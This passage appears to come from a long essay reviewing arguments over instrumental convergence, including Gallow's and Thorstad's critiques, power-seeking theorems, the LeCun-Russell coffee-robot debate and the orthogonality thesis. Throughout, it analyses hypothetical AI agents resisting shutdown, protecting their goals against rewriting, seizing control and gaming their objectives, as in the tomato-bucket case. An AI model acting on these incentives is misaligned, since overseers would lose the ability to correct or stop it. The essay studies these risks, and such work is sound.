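Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion by assigning probabilities to an agent's possible desires and asking what it would be rational for that agent to do. He calls each way things could turn out a "world" and gives it a number for how well it satisfies the agent. These numbers are random, subject to three conditions. First, the expected satisfaction is the same for every world. Second, a world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by it. Third, how much the agent likes some worlds is independent of how much it likes the others.

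Gallow proves that under these conditions, an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts whose expected consequences differ. This includes choices between living and dying, and between taking people's resources and leaving them alone. Every set of desires that favours one act has a mirror image that favours the other.

The junction robot stays on 3 times out of 4, which is consistent with Gallow's proof. The robot has four plans, since it can switch itself off or go to any of the three rooms. For any two of these plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, as the proof requires. Three of the four begin with staying on, so a robot that chooses the best plan probably begins that way. This is one of the biases Gallow finds in agents with random desires, which are somewhat drawn to acts that allow them more choices later.

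The second bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might produce, and averages are less often extreme than single values. Suppose an agent can choose world 1, world 2, or a coin toss between worlds 3 and 4, and the value it places on each world is drawn at random from the same bell curve. The coin toss is its best option about 30% of the time, and each certain option is best about 35% of the time. The coin toss is also less likely than either certain option to be the worst.

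The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom expected. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes that finding and argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources as such. An agent that makes itself cleverer may find it harder to foresee its own later choices, so enhancement may leave more to chance. Similarly, if an agent is highly novel and disruptive, its survival may make the world less predictable. The bias towards later choices then favours survival, while the bias against chance favours death. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would outweigh the other in such a decision.

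Suppose the robot knows which world will result if it switches off, but each room could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, with a different four for each room. If the robot's desires follow bell curves, the chance that staying on is best falls from 75% to about 65%. More uncertainty would lower it further, but not below 50%, because switching off beats any single room only half the time. In this example, then, Gallow's second bias can weaken the case for survival but not reverse it. A reversal would require several ways of shutting down that the agent might value differently.

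Some of Gallow's premises are open to question. A machine that wants paperclips would give similar scores to two worlds with similar numbers of paperclips, so knowing how much it likes one would reveal a great deal about the other. Gallow's third condition rules this out. He also assumes that an agent may care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. A machine that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to seize more processors, even if the interruption would eventually yield more digits. Gallow defends this assumption by arguing that real agents face decisions with that much detail. It does make his model more realistic, but it also allows any act to have some attraction of its own, which makes strong convergence harder to find.

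Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. That is a reasonable judgement about the default outcome, but it is not very reassuring. He also proves that an agent choosing among *n* acts has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act. If a machine with random desires had four available acts, and one of them was overpowering humanity, it would have at least a 1 in 8 chance of choosing that act. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

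### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether theorems like those of Turner and colleagues can support fears about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. As part of his case, he distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it would actually pursue. He also raises three challenges to the theorems themselves.

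One objection to the theorems is that they establish the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe requires machines that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems concern machines that avoid shutdown. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people could not stop a machine that was already trying to take over, but not why the machine would try. Calling the result power-seeking doesn't help, because power in this sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, which even a machine that wanted to save the whales would seek.

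This objection is strong against the claim that power-seeking machines would kill everyone. It has less force against the weaker claim that they would subordinate people to some degree, since a machine that resists shutdown already does so. The theorems don't establish how many other decisions such a machine would have to take away from people to stay on.

Thorstad next argues that engineers could easily remove the threat the theorems describe. Suppose they replace the agent's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave the network. Thorstad calls this network Dreamland and suggests that its states could be internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, and the theorem that favours keeping options open now favours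 going there.

Six dream states are enough to show the effect in the junction robot example. Replacing the single off state with them gives nine outcomes, six in Dreamland and three in the rooms. If the scores are random and symmetric, the highest score belongs to a dream state in 6 cases out of 9. The chance that the robot goes to one of the rooms therefore falls from 3/4 to 1/3, although the rooms have not changed.

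Defenders of the theorems can respond in two ways, and Thorstad thinks both have drawbacks. They can accept that most agents would retire to Dreamland, which would give engineers an easy solution. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognise the dream states as essentially the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second reply, but it abandons the method of counting, because an agent that treats six states as one is no longer assigning values to states at random.

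The second reply is surely right about many agents. A paperclip maximizer would score all six dream states at zero, since none of them contains paperclips. Merging the six into one returns the chance of staying on to 3/4. But the same reasoning applies to the rooms. If the robot cares only about something that none of the rooms contains, they should be merged too, and the chance of staying on falls to 1/2. The answer depends on which differences matter to the agent, so an observer who knows nothing about its goals has no neutral way to count the states.

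A defender could still argue that companies build machines to change things in the world, so the machines' goals will probably distinguish more finely between outcomes in the world than between ways of counting sheep. That seems plausible, but it is an argument about the goals designers are likely to produce, and the theorem doesn't make it more plausible.

The last challenge concerns the shuffled reward functions. An agent acts on the values it has, so how it would behave with shuffled values does not directly predict how it will behave. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. He values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those numbers, six rank helping highest and 18 rank a crime highest, the same 18 to 6 split that favours the junction robot staying on. Yet nobody would conclude that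 Thorstad had a 3 in 4 chance of becoming a criminal. His upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and adding more possible crimes to the list would barely change how likely he was to commit one.

Thorstad argues that a superintelligent machine with some capacity for moral learning, trained on reasonable if imperfect data, would likewise not have acquired its values at random. He thinks it could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This claim goes further than the old lady example supports. The example shows that counting shuffled values is a poor guide when something reliable shapes the values, but not that training shapes a machine's values as reliably as an upbringing shapes a person's. Turner and colleagues had also warned that good reward functions may be hard to specify.

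### Do trained systems resemble random draws?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) brings the theorems closer to real training by removing the requirement that the agent behave optimally. It is enough for the decision-making process to be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect its choices towards other outcomes. If a developer can train the junction robot to go to any of the three rooms just by moving the reward, the training process is retargetable. The result covers a wide range of decision-makers, some far from optimal, and the paper illustrates it with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The objection that real systems never find optimal policies therefore does not apply to this result. But it still counts settings and does not establish which ones developers will use.

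Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent acquires a goal during training and that this goal must be consistent with its behaviour there. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The set usually includes goals that the designers didn't intend. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

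Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Training did not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping rewards among those states always yields another compatible goal. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of another unvisited state, one the agent can reach and keep returning to, makes carrying on best. With *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* distinct counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The fraction is at least 3/4 with three such states, as with the junction robot, and at least 9/10 with nine.

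This is an advance on drawing goals from the set of all possible ones, because it shows that good behaviour in training does not by itself rule out shutdown avoidance later. But the result depends on several strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. Among other things, the agent has to value the future highly, and its new situation must not lead back to any state it met in training. All rewards must also be zero or higher. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for a recurring state repeatedly. At a discount rate of 0.9, a state that it reaches on the next step and never leaves is worth ten times its reward. If rewards could be negative, staying on could instead add up to a loss. A cleaning robot that lost a point for every minute it ran might score higher by switching off.

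The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every member equally likely. CoinRun gives some reason to doubt this. The agent learned the wrong goal, but it still headed for the same place as it had in training. An arbitrary shuffle of the rewards in unfamiliar states would usually produce a much stranger goal. If trained systems tend to extend old patterns to new situations, their goals will fall in a small, unrepresentative part of the compatible set, and *n*/(*n* + 1) will be a poor estimate of how often they avoid shutdown.

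Training could make a system more or less likely to accept shutdown. A system that learned to let people interrupt it during training might keep doing so, while one that learned to push past every obstacle might treat the off switch as another obstacle. Experiments on how AI models respond to interference can help show which pattern a given kind of training produces. Developers can also make shutdown part of training by rewarding a system when it stops on request. The theorem would then no longer apply directly, because it assumes that the agent has never visited the shutdown state.

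## The argument that machines will not seek to dominate

Some scientists think most of the danger that machines will seek to dominate disappears because engineers choose how to train them, whereas nobody chose how humans evolved. On their view, people want power because their ancestors competed for food and mates, and machines have no such ancestors. Philosophers have separately suggested that a machine might never pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Both views look weaker when applied to an agent that gives people exactly zero weight, because several of the arguments for them assume that the agent cares about something besides its task.

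### Dominance as an evolved drive

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence does not itself supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals their goals by building instincts for survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

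Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker making the same point about people. Pinker offers women as an example of an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh restated the view in a 2026 newspaper column, arguing that humans evolved under scarcity and tribal competition and project the resulting habits onto machines.

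Pinker's example of women is good evidence that intelligence alone does not make an agent want to rule others. But Omohundro and Bostrom never claimed that it did, and the premise that intelligence supplies no goals is close to Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. Their argument applies even to a machine with a harmless goal. Boudry also points out in a footnote that women have a strong instinct for self-preservation and will not let other people rewrite their life goals. The example therefore counts against the claim that machines will seek conquest, but not against the claim that they will resist being switched off.

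Machines might still acquire evolved drives through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that competition between developers already exposes AI systems to it. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friedrich reply that AI development resembles the domestication of animals, because designers decide which systems get to "reproduce" and favour the friendly and obedient ones. Boudry grants that the comparison could fail if someone deliberately breeds robots by making them fight for survival, or if systems "go feral", escaping human control and copying themselves. After enough rounds of selection in the wild, the survivors would probably resist being switched off, so he suggests a ban on self-replicating AI.

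The domestication argument gives a reason to expect that machines will not lust for power, but a weaker reason to expect that they will care about people. Breeders can select only for what they observe, and an indifferent machine may also behave well while people are watching.

### Goals with an end

Another of Boudry's arguments concerns the kind of goal a machine has. A chess program about to deliver checkmate will not resist being unplugged, because its goal covers only one game, or even one move. Human goals, by contrast, persist across situations. Boudry recommends that designers give AI systems conditional and time-bounded goals, such as optimizing something only while running and always subject to further instructions. Designers might also add a clause that sets the system's reward to zero if it ever resists shutdown.

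A clause that cancels a machine's score if it resists shutdown could work on a machine that gives people no weight. Suppose a machine earns one point for each part it makes, and it has made 40 of a possible 100 when an engineer comes to switch it off. It keeps 40 points if it complies and gets none if it resists, so it complies. But if it had more than a 40% chance of resisting without triggering the clause, it would expect more than 40 points from resisting. If the engineer came before it had made any parts, complying would score no better than resisting. The machine might also persuade the engineer to come back tomorrow, which would not obviously count as resistance.

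"Only while running" has a similar gap, because a machine that scores points only while it runs can score more by running longer. Removing that incentive would require an objective that treats the stopping time as given and rewards the machine only for how well it works until then. Boudry is right that designers need not give a machine an unlimited goal, but writing a limited one takes more care than his examples suggest.

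### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an argument among several leading researchers that began when LeCun shared the 2019 essay online. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described a small Markov decision process in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot will necessarily press the button as part of its best plan, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

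Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and he was right for his model. But the robot will press the button "however small" the chance of interference only if pressing has no downside for the robot. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, pressing delays it by one step, and the robot discounts each step by a factor of 0.9. Pressing is then worth only 0.9, so the robot leaves the person alone unless the chance of interference is above 10%.

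Zador made a similar objection, arguing that killing people would be risky for a robot that was not omnipotent, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He added that an omnipotent robot would have other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The point about retaliation applies fully to an indifferent agent, since it depends on the danger to the robot and not on whether harming people is wrong. The force field is less reassuring, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

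LeCun gave five replies of his own. The table tests each of them against a robot that cares only about coffee.

| LeCun's reply | Does it hold if people have zero weight? |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to survive | Yes, if the task really ends, but the reason remains until then |
| Only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms | No, because the safeguards give the robot something to care about besides coffee |
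| Designers will have a way to add new terms when they see bad behaviour | Only if the robot can't prevent the change, since its present objective gives it a reason to |
| Even a very intelligent machine is open to physical attack, as people are to viruses | Yes, while people can still reach it and damage it |
| A machine built solely to stop the rogue one would win, given similar computing resources | Yes, if specialised machines really do beat general ones in such a contest |

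The replies about physical attack and a rival machine concern how powerful the robot is, so its indifference does not weaken them. The reply about safeguards mattered most to LeCun. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave them out. LeCun thus largely conceded Russell's point about a robot without safeguards but denied that anyone would build one. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

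Both sides then used Facebook as evidence. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and that people ordinarily correct bad objectives this way. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which was the mistake LeCun had said only stupid designers would make. The example supports both of them. People noticed the problem and changed the objective, but only after the system had been running on the old one, and the system had no means of resisting the change.

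Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who did most to moderate the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing such mismatches, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk of extinction. Bengio also worried that as machines and companies grew more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time for correction. LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was about how likely people were to accidentally build a system with a bad, unmodifiable objective and enough power to threaten humanity's existence. That likelihood depends on engineering and institutions, so it cannot be determined from the animal evidence or Russell's model.

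### Objective-driven AI

LeCun also told Russell that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained systems on an objective in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without consulting it. LeCun's own design for future AI would change that, because the machine would consult its objective every time it acted. The slides of LeCun (2023) set out the process:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, perhaps with help from memory.
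2. The machine imagines a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the state that would result.
3. A task objective measures how far that predicted state is from the goal.
4. Guardrail objectives, which are immutable, add costs for unsafe outcomes.
5. The machine searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes these objectives.

In the simplest version, the machine adds the costs together:

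total cost of a plan = task cost + guardrail costs

This machine is an optimizer that minimizes costs instead of maximizing scores. Without guardrails that mention people, it would be indifferent to them. LeCun is therefore proposing a way to avoid building indifferent agents, and the design can be only as safe as its guardrails are complete. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports his examples of guardrails, which include not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

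Suppose a coffee robot has to cross a busy hall. It loses one point for each minute the trip takes, and its only guardrail is a 50-point penalty for hitting someone. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight through the crowd | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Wait for the hall to empty | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lock the doors so that nobody else comes in, then cross | 3 | 0 | **3** |

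The robot locks the doors, which hurts nobody but gives it control over who may use the hall. If its designers add a penalty of 20 for locking doors, it will wait, unless it can clear the hall faster by setting off the fire alarm. This illustrates Mallah's objection to listing caveats. A rule about knives protects people's bodies, but their resources, their beliefs and their control over the machine need protection too.

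LeCun's broader guardrail of subservience to humans is meant to cover more of this at once, but its wording would matter a great deal. If it penalizes the robot for disobeying an order, the robot can avoid the penalty by obeying or by making sure that nobody gives the order. A better guardrail would refer to what people would have said if the robot had asked them, which requires the world model to predict people's wishes as well as their movements. The guardrail would also have to settle whose wishes count when two people in the hall disagree.

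The size of the penalty is also hard to set. If the penalty for a collision were equal to 50 minutes of delay, the robot would run someone over to save more than 50 minutes. An infinite penalty would prevent that, but it would also rule out any plan with the slightest chance of a collision, so the robot might never move. The designers would have to decide how much risk to accept.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module that combines a hard-wired "intrinsic cost", which measures the agent's immediate discomfort, with a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Damage to the agent is one example of discomfort. It makes sense for a robot to avoid falling down the stairs, but treating damage as discomfort builds in the kind of reason for self-preservation that machines would lack, according to the 2019 essay. Boudry would leave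 that reason out. He rejects the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must protect its own existence, and thinks an AI should be indifferent to shutdown by authorized people.

The critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that the design might lead to controllable and kind machines, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. The fixed guardrails also seem to conflict with LeCun's insistence in 2019 that people must be able to update objectives when bad effects appear. They are compatible if "immutable" means that the machine can't change its guardrails but its engineers can. In that case, the guardrails must also give the machine a reason not to obstruct the engineers.

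LeCun still holds to this plan. In slides dated 1 April, LeCun (2026) says that the agentic systems of his new company, AMI Labs, use a world model to search for actions. He lists the complete architecture, in which safety guardrails constrain that search, as a long-term vision.

### Mothers instead of assistants

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, agrees with Russell that machines don't need an evolved drive to resist people. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton told a conference in August 2025 that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. When asked whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has a survival instinct, he appealed to what any sufficiently intelligent agent would realize if it could create subgoals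 (*Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

At the conference, Hinton also rejected the idea of keeping AI submissive. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton expects systems much smarter than people to find ways around any such arrangement. He proposed giving them "maternal instincts" instead, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He has kept making the proposal, including in a Canadian radio interview in February 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

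LeCun replied that Hinton was offering a simplified version of objective-driven AI. In a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he names submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, and compares hard-wired guardrails to the instincts evolution gave parents. Both proposals include empathy and would give people a positive weight. They differ on who should be in charge, since LeCun wants machines to submit to people and Hinton thinks submission will fail.

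A machine that cares about people's welfare may still manage their lives. According to TechCentral.ie, Hinton says that people need AI mothers, not AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". A baby can get fed by crying, but it doesn't choose where the family lives or when to go to bed. Hinton's proposal therefore addresses the fear of extinction better than the fear of losing control.

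Hinton also expects most such machines to keep their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. Bostrom offered the same reassurance about friendly superintelligence in 2003. Both rely on instrumental convergence, since they assume an agent will protect the goals it already has.

### When useful things are not worth pursuing

Thorstad, whose objections to the theorems concern how they count goals, also objects to the wording of Bostrom's thesis. He finds two claims in it and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe needs:

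- *Goal Realization*: several things, such as money or survival, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

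Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, and Thorstad argues that the inference fails. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even larger. Most people want to be paid and few rob banks, but almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity, partly, Thorstad thinks, because most people find the prospect unappealing.

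His example depends on scruples. An agent with *w* at zero and nothing else in its objective does not care about the bank's customers, fairness or the law. It would rob the bank whenever it could get away with it and the money was worth more to its task than the trouble of taking it. The example therefore shows that Goal Pursuit does not follow for agents in general, but it does not show this for an indifferent optimizer.

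Part of the objection still holds, because an indifferent agent may lose more than it gains by seeking more power, and so might stop well short of taking over. Suppose that guarding its off switch gives a machine a 99% chance of finishing its task. Seizing the whole city would raise this to 99.9% if it succeeded, but a failed attempt would destroy the machine. The machine does better by seizing the city only if the risk of failure is below about 0.9%. It would therefore hold back only until it was strong enough, unlike people, whose scruples restrain them however strong they become.

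LeCun made the related claim in the 2019 exchange that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hard-wired ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. In an optimizer, however, an instrumental goal matters exactly as much as it contributes to the final goal. If switching the coffee robot off guarantees that it fails, staying on until it delivers the coffee is worth as much to it as the coffee. Orangutans may have little to gain from dominating each other, or they may not plan in this way.

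Thorstad would ask why anyone should expect an indifferent optimizer to exist. He accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, since even one that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The argument for catastrophe requires much worse misalignment, and he describes two forms it could take. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent assigns far too little disvalue to human disempowerment. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that achievable progress on that goal outweighs the disvalue. An agent with *w* at zero is the extreme case of both, because it assigns disempowerment no disvalue, so any gain outweighs it.

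Thorstad concedes that training often produces goals that nobody intended. One agent scored points for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to collect keys as well as open chests, and in places with many keys it ignored the chests. He judges that no known case is nearly as misaligned as a catastrophe would require, and notes that many involve very simple systems. He also makes a separate argument based on the moral understanding of language models.

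The tomato case is more worrying than its results suggest. The agent gave no weight to dry plants it couldn't see, and the damage was small because the agent had little power. Small accidents with weak systems are therefore poor evidence that their objectives leave out little of importance. Thorstad is still right that a designer who overlooks a tomato plant might not overlook all of humanity, and that anyone who predicts such an oversight needs to explain how it would get through testing.

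### The timing problem

In their 2025 paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object to only one of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, preserving one's present final goals. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require it. Instrumental rationality requires taking suitable means to the ends one has. A woman who intends to run a marathon but never trains fails at this. If she gives up on the marathon, not training is no longer a failure, because she no longer has the end that training would serve. Similarly, abandoning a goal is not a failure of instrumental rationality, because the agent no longer has the end that preserving the goal would serve.

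This objection still applies when *w* is zero, because it does not assume that the agent cares about anything besides its task. Its weakness is that an agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it has when it chooses. Suppose a machine will make 100 paperclips a day for ten days, and this morning it can agree to an overnight rewrite that will have it make staples from tomorrow. If it agrees, it will make 100 paperclips, and if it refuses, it will make 1,000. The rewritten machine would not object to making staples, but the machine deciding today is still a paperclip maximizer. It judges agreeing, like any other act, by how many paperclips will result, so it refuses.

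An optimizer that looks ahead would therefore usually keep its goal, whether or not abandoning it would be irrational. The timing problem applies more strongly to agents that are rational only in the weaker sense of not neglecting their current ends. They might lose their goals over time, as people lose their ambitions, without breaking any rule of instrumental rationality.

If goals can lapse in this way, people might find it easier to correct a machine with a bad goal, but Hinton could no longer count on a maternal machine to stay that way. Machines would also keep their other instrumental goals. A machine making paperclips would still need electricity and steel, even if it might later stop wanting paperclips.

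## Whether intelligence or human data brings moral concern

An indifferent machine has no moral reference point. LeCun and Hinton would have engineers build one in deliberately, but others expect machines to acquire one anyway. Some philosophers think that a mind better than people at reasoning about everything else would also reason better about right and wrong, and would act on its conclusions. More recently, philosophers have pointed out that developers train language models on human writing, which is full of moral judgements. Both arguments face the difficulty that a machine could know what is right without being moved to do it.

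### Stepping back from the board

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual case for catastrophe relies on two senses of "intelligence". When its proponents predict that superintelligent AI will escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which is the full range of human abilities and more. When they defend the orthogonality thesis, they mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has. People sometimes reconsider their goals, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never reconsider its goals, but it might also resemble a chess program that has no information about anything outside the board.

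Müller and Cannon use the example of AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, much stronger version of a real program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, the program works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon argue that if it can think beyond the board to consider its power supply, it should also be able to consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that it could do the first but not the second.

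Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can think any thought a person can, including the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. But to an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the statement would be false if killing everyone left its number of wins unchanged. The statement could instead mean something that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could then see that the statement was true and carry on as before, because it cares only about Go.

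The same problem arises when a machine reflects on its whole goal. Häggström expects a paperclip maximizer to judge any new goal by the number of paperclips, as in the staples example, and so to keep the goal it has. Müller and Cannon answer that people do revise their goals. But a woman who gives up a well-paid job to look after her father already cared about both money and her father, so she could judge one concern by the other, whereas an agent with a single, precise objective has no other concern by which to judge it.

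Häggström allows one way out, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires three disputed claims to be true together:

- *moral realism*: there is an objectively true morality;
- *moral cognitivism*, in his sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is;
- *moral internalism*, in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it will act on it.

Someone who gave each of the three claims an independent 50% chance would give all three together a 12.5% chance. Of these claims, internalism rules out an agent that knows what is right and is unmoved. Kant thought that moral insight brings motivation with it, while Hume denied that beliefs can motivate anyone without some desire. Even if Kant was right, the motivation may be too weak to determine what the agent does. People often do what they admit is wrong, and a defender of Kant can say that they had some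 motivation to do the right thing but a stronger motivation to do something else. A machine might also have some motivation to do the right thing and still do the wrong one, just as the dam planner flooded the village despite giving welfare a tiny positive weight.

Müller and Cannon doubt that the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation helps the case for catastrophe, partly because they wonder whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But a Go program without moral motivation would still be motivated to win at Go. Bostrom distinguished moral insight from motivation as early as 2003. He expected that a superintelligence could easily surpass people at moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, but he left its original motivations up to its designers.

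The Tall Order might not save people even if it were true. Häggström takes a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. A machine that obeyed it would convert matter into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are inefficient by that measure. A less extreme morality might give weight to people's welfare but little to their choices, and a machine that followed it could subordinate everyone without violating it.

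Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but does not claim to refute it. He concedes that his defence of the paperclip maximizer is partly circular, since it assumes that stable goals of that kind are possible, which the Tall Order denies. He concludes that the possibility that the Tall Order is true lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. That seems right, but Müller and Cannon have still shown that the orthogonality thesis needs support from a view about motivation, because defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals does not establish it.

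### Goals too vague to write down

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to show that intelligence leads to ethics without relying on moral truths that compel every agent. He begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal. A paperclip maximizer would need to know whether staples count as paperclips, and whether a clip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left for it to hold. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn its final goal.

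Learning a final goal looks impossible because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its goal for a reason, it must be applying some standard, and that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, most readers think he has improved, not merely changed.

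Petersen's answer is coherence, which means making one's beliefs and aims fit together while keeping all of them open to revision. He thinks coherence gives a machine enough guidance to fill in a vague goal, but is too formal to be a goal itself. A person does something similar when she works out what her vague ambition to live well requires.

Petersen then argues that seeking coherence among its goals would lead the machine to consider other people's goals. A machine that plans ahead relies on its later versions to continue its work. Because software can split, copy itself and change, there is no sharp line between a later version of the machine and a separate descendant with the same goal. Petersen applies similar reasoning to the designers. They built the machine to pursue their goals, just as it builds its successors to pursue its own, so it would consider what they wanted and conclude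 that they wanted *useful* paperclips. The designers' goals in turn overlap with other people's. A machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's successors back to its designers. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to care what its successors want, since they will affect how many paperclips there are, but it has no such reason to adopt its designers' wishes. Similarly, a woman may understand exactly why her parents raised her to be a violinist and still become a plumber. The designers' wishes would guide the machine if it already aimed to do what they meant, but then somebody has given it a goal that refers to people, and coherence did not produce that goal. Coherence alone is compatible with great cruelty. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of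 a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many clips as possible of a given alloy, shape and size. Training may create another exception, since the CoinRun agent learned its unintended goal without having to interpret anyone's intentions.

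### Goals given in words

Even if intelligence does not guarantee moral concern, indifferent machines may still be unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and then use it as though it showed what is probable. The probability of indifference depends on how developers build their machines. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputed Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially hard to implement, and optimists have since based a more specific argument on language models.

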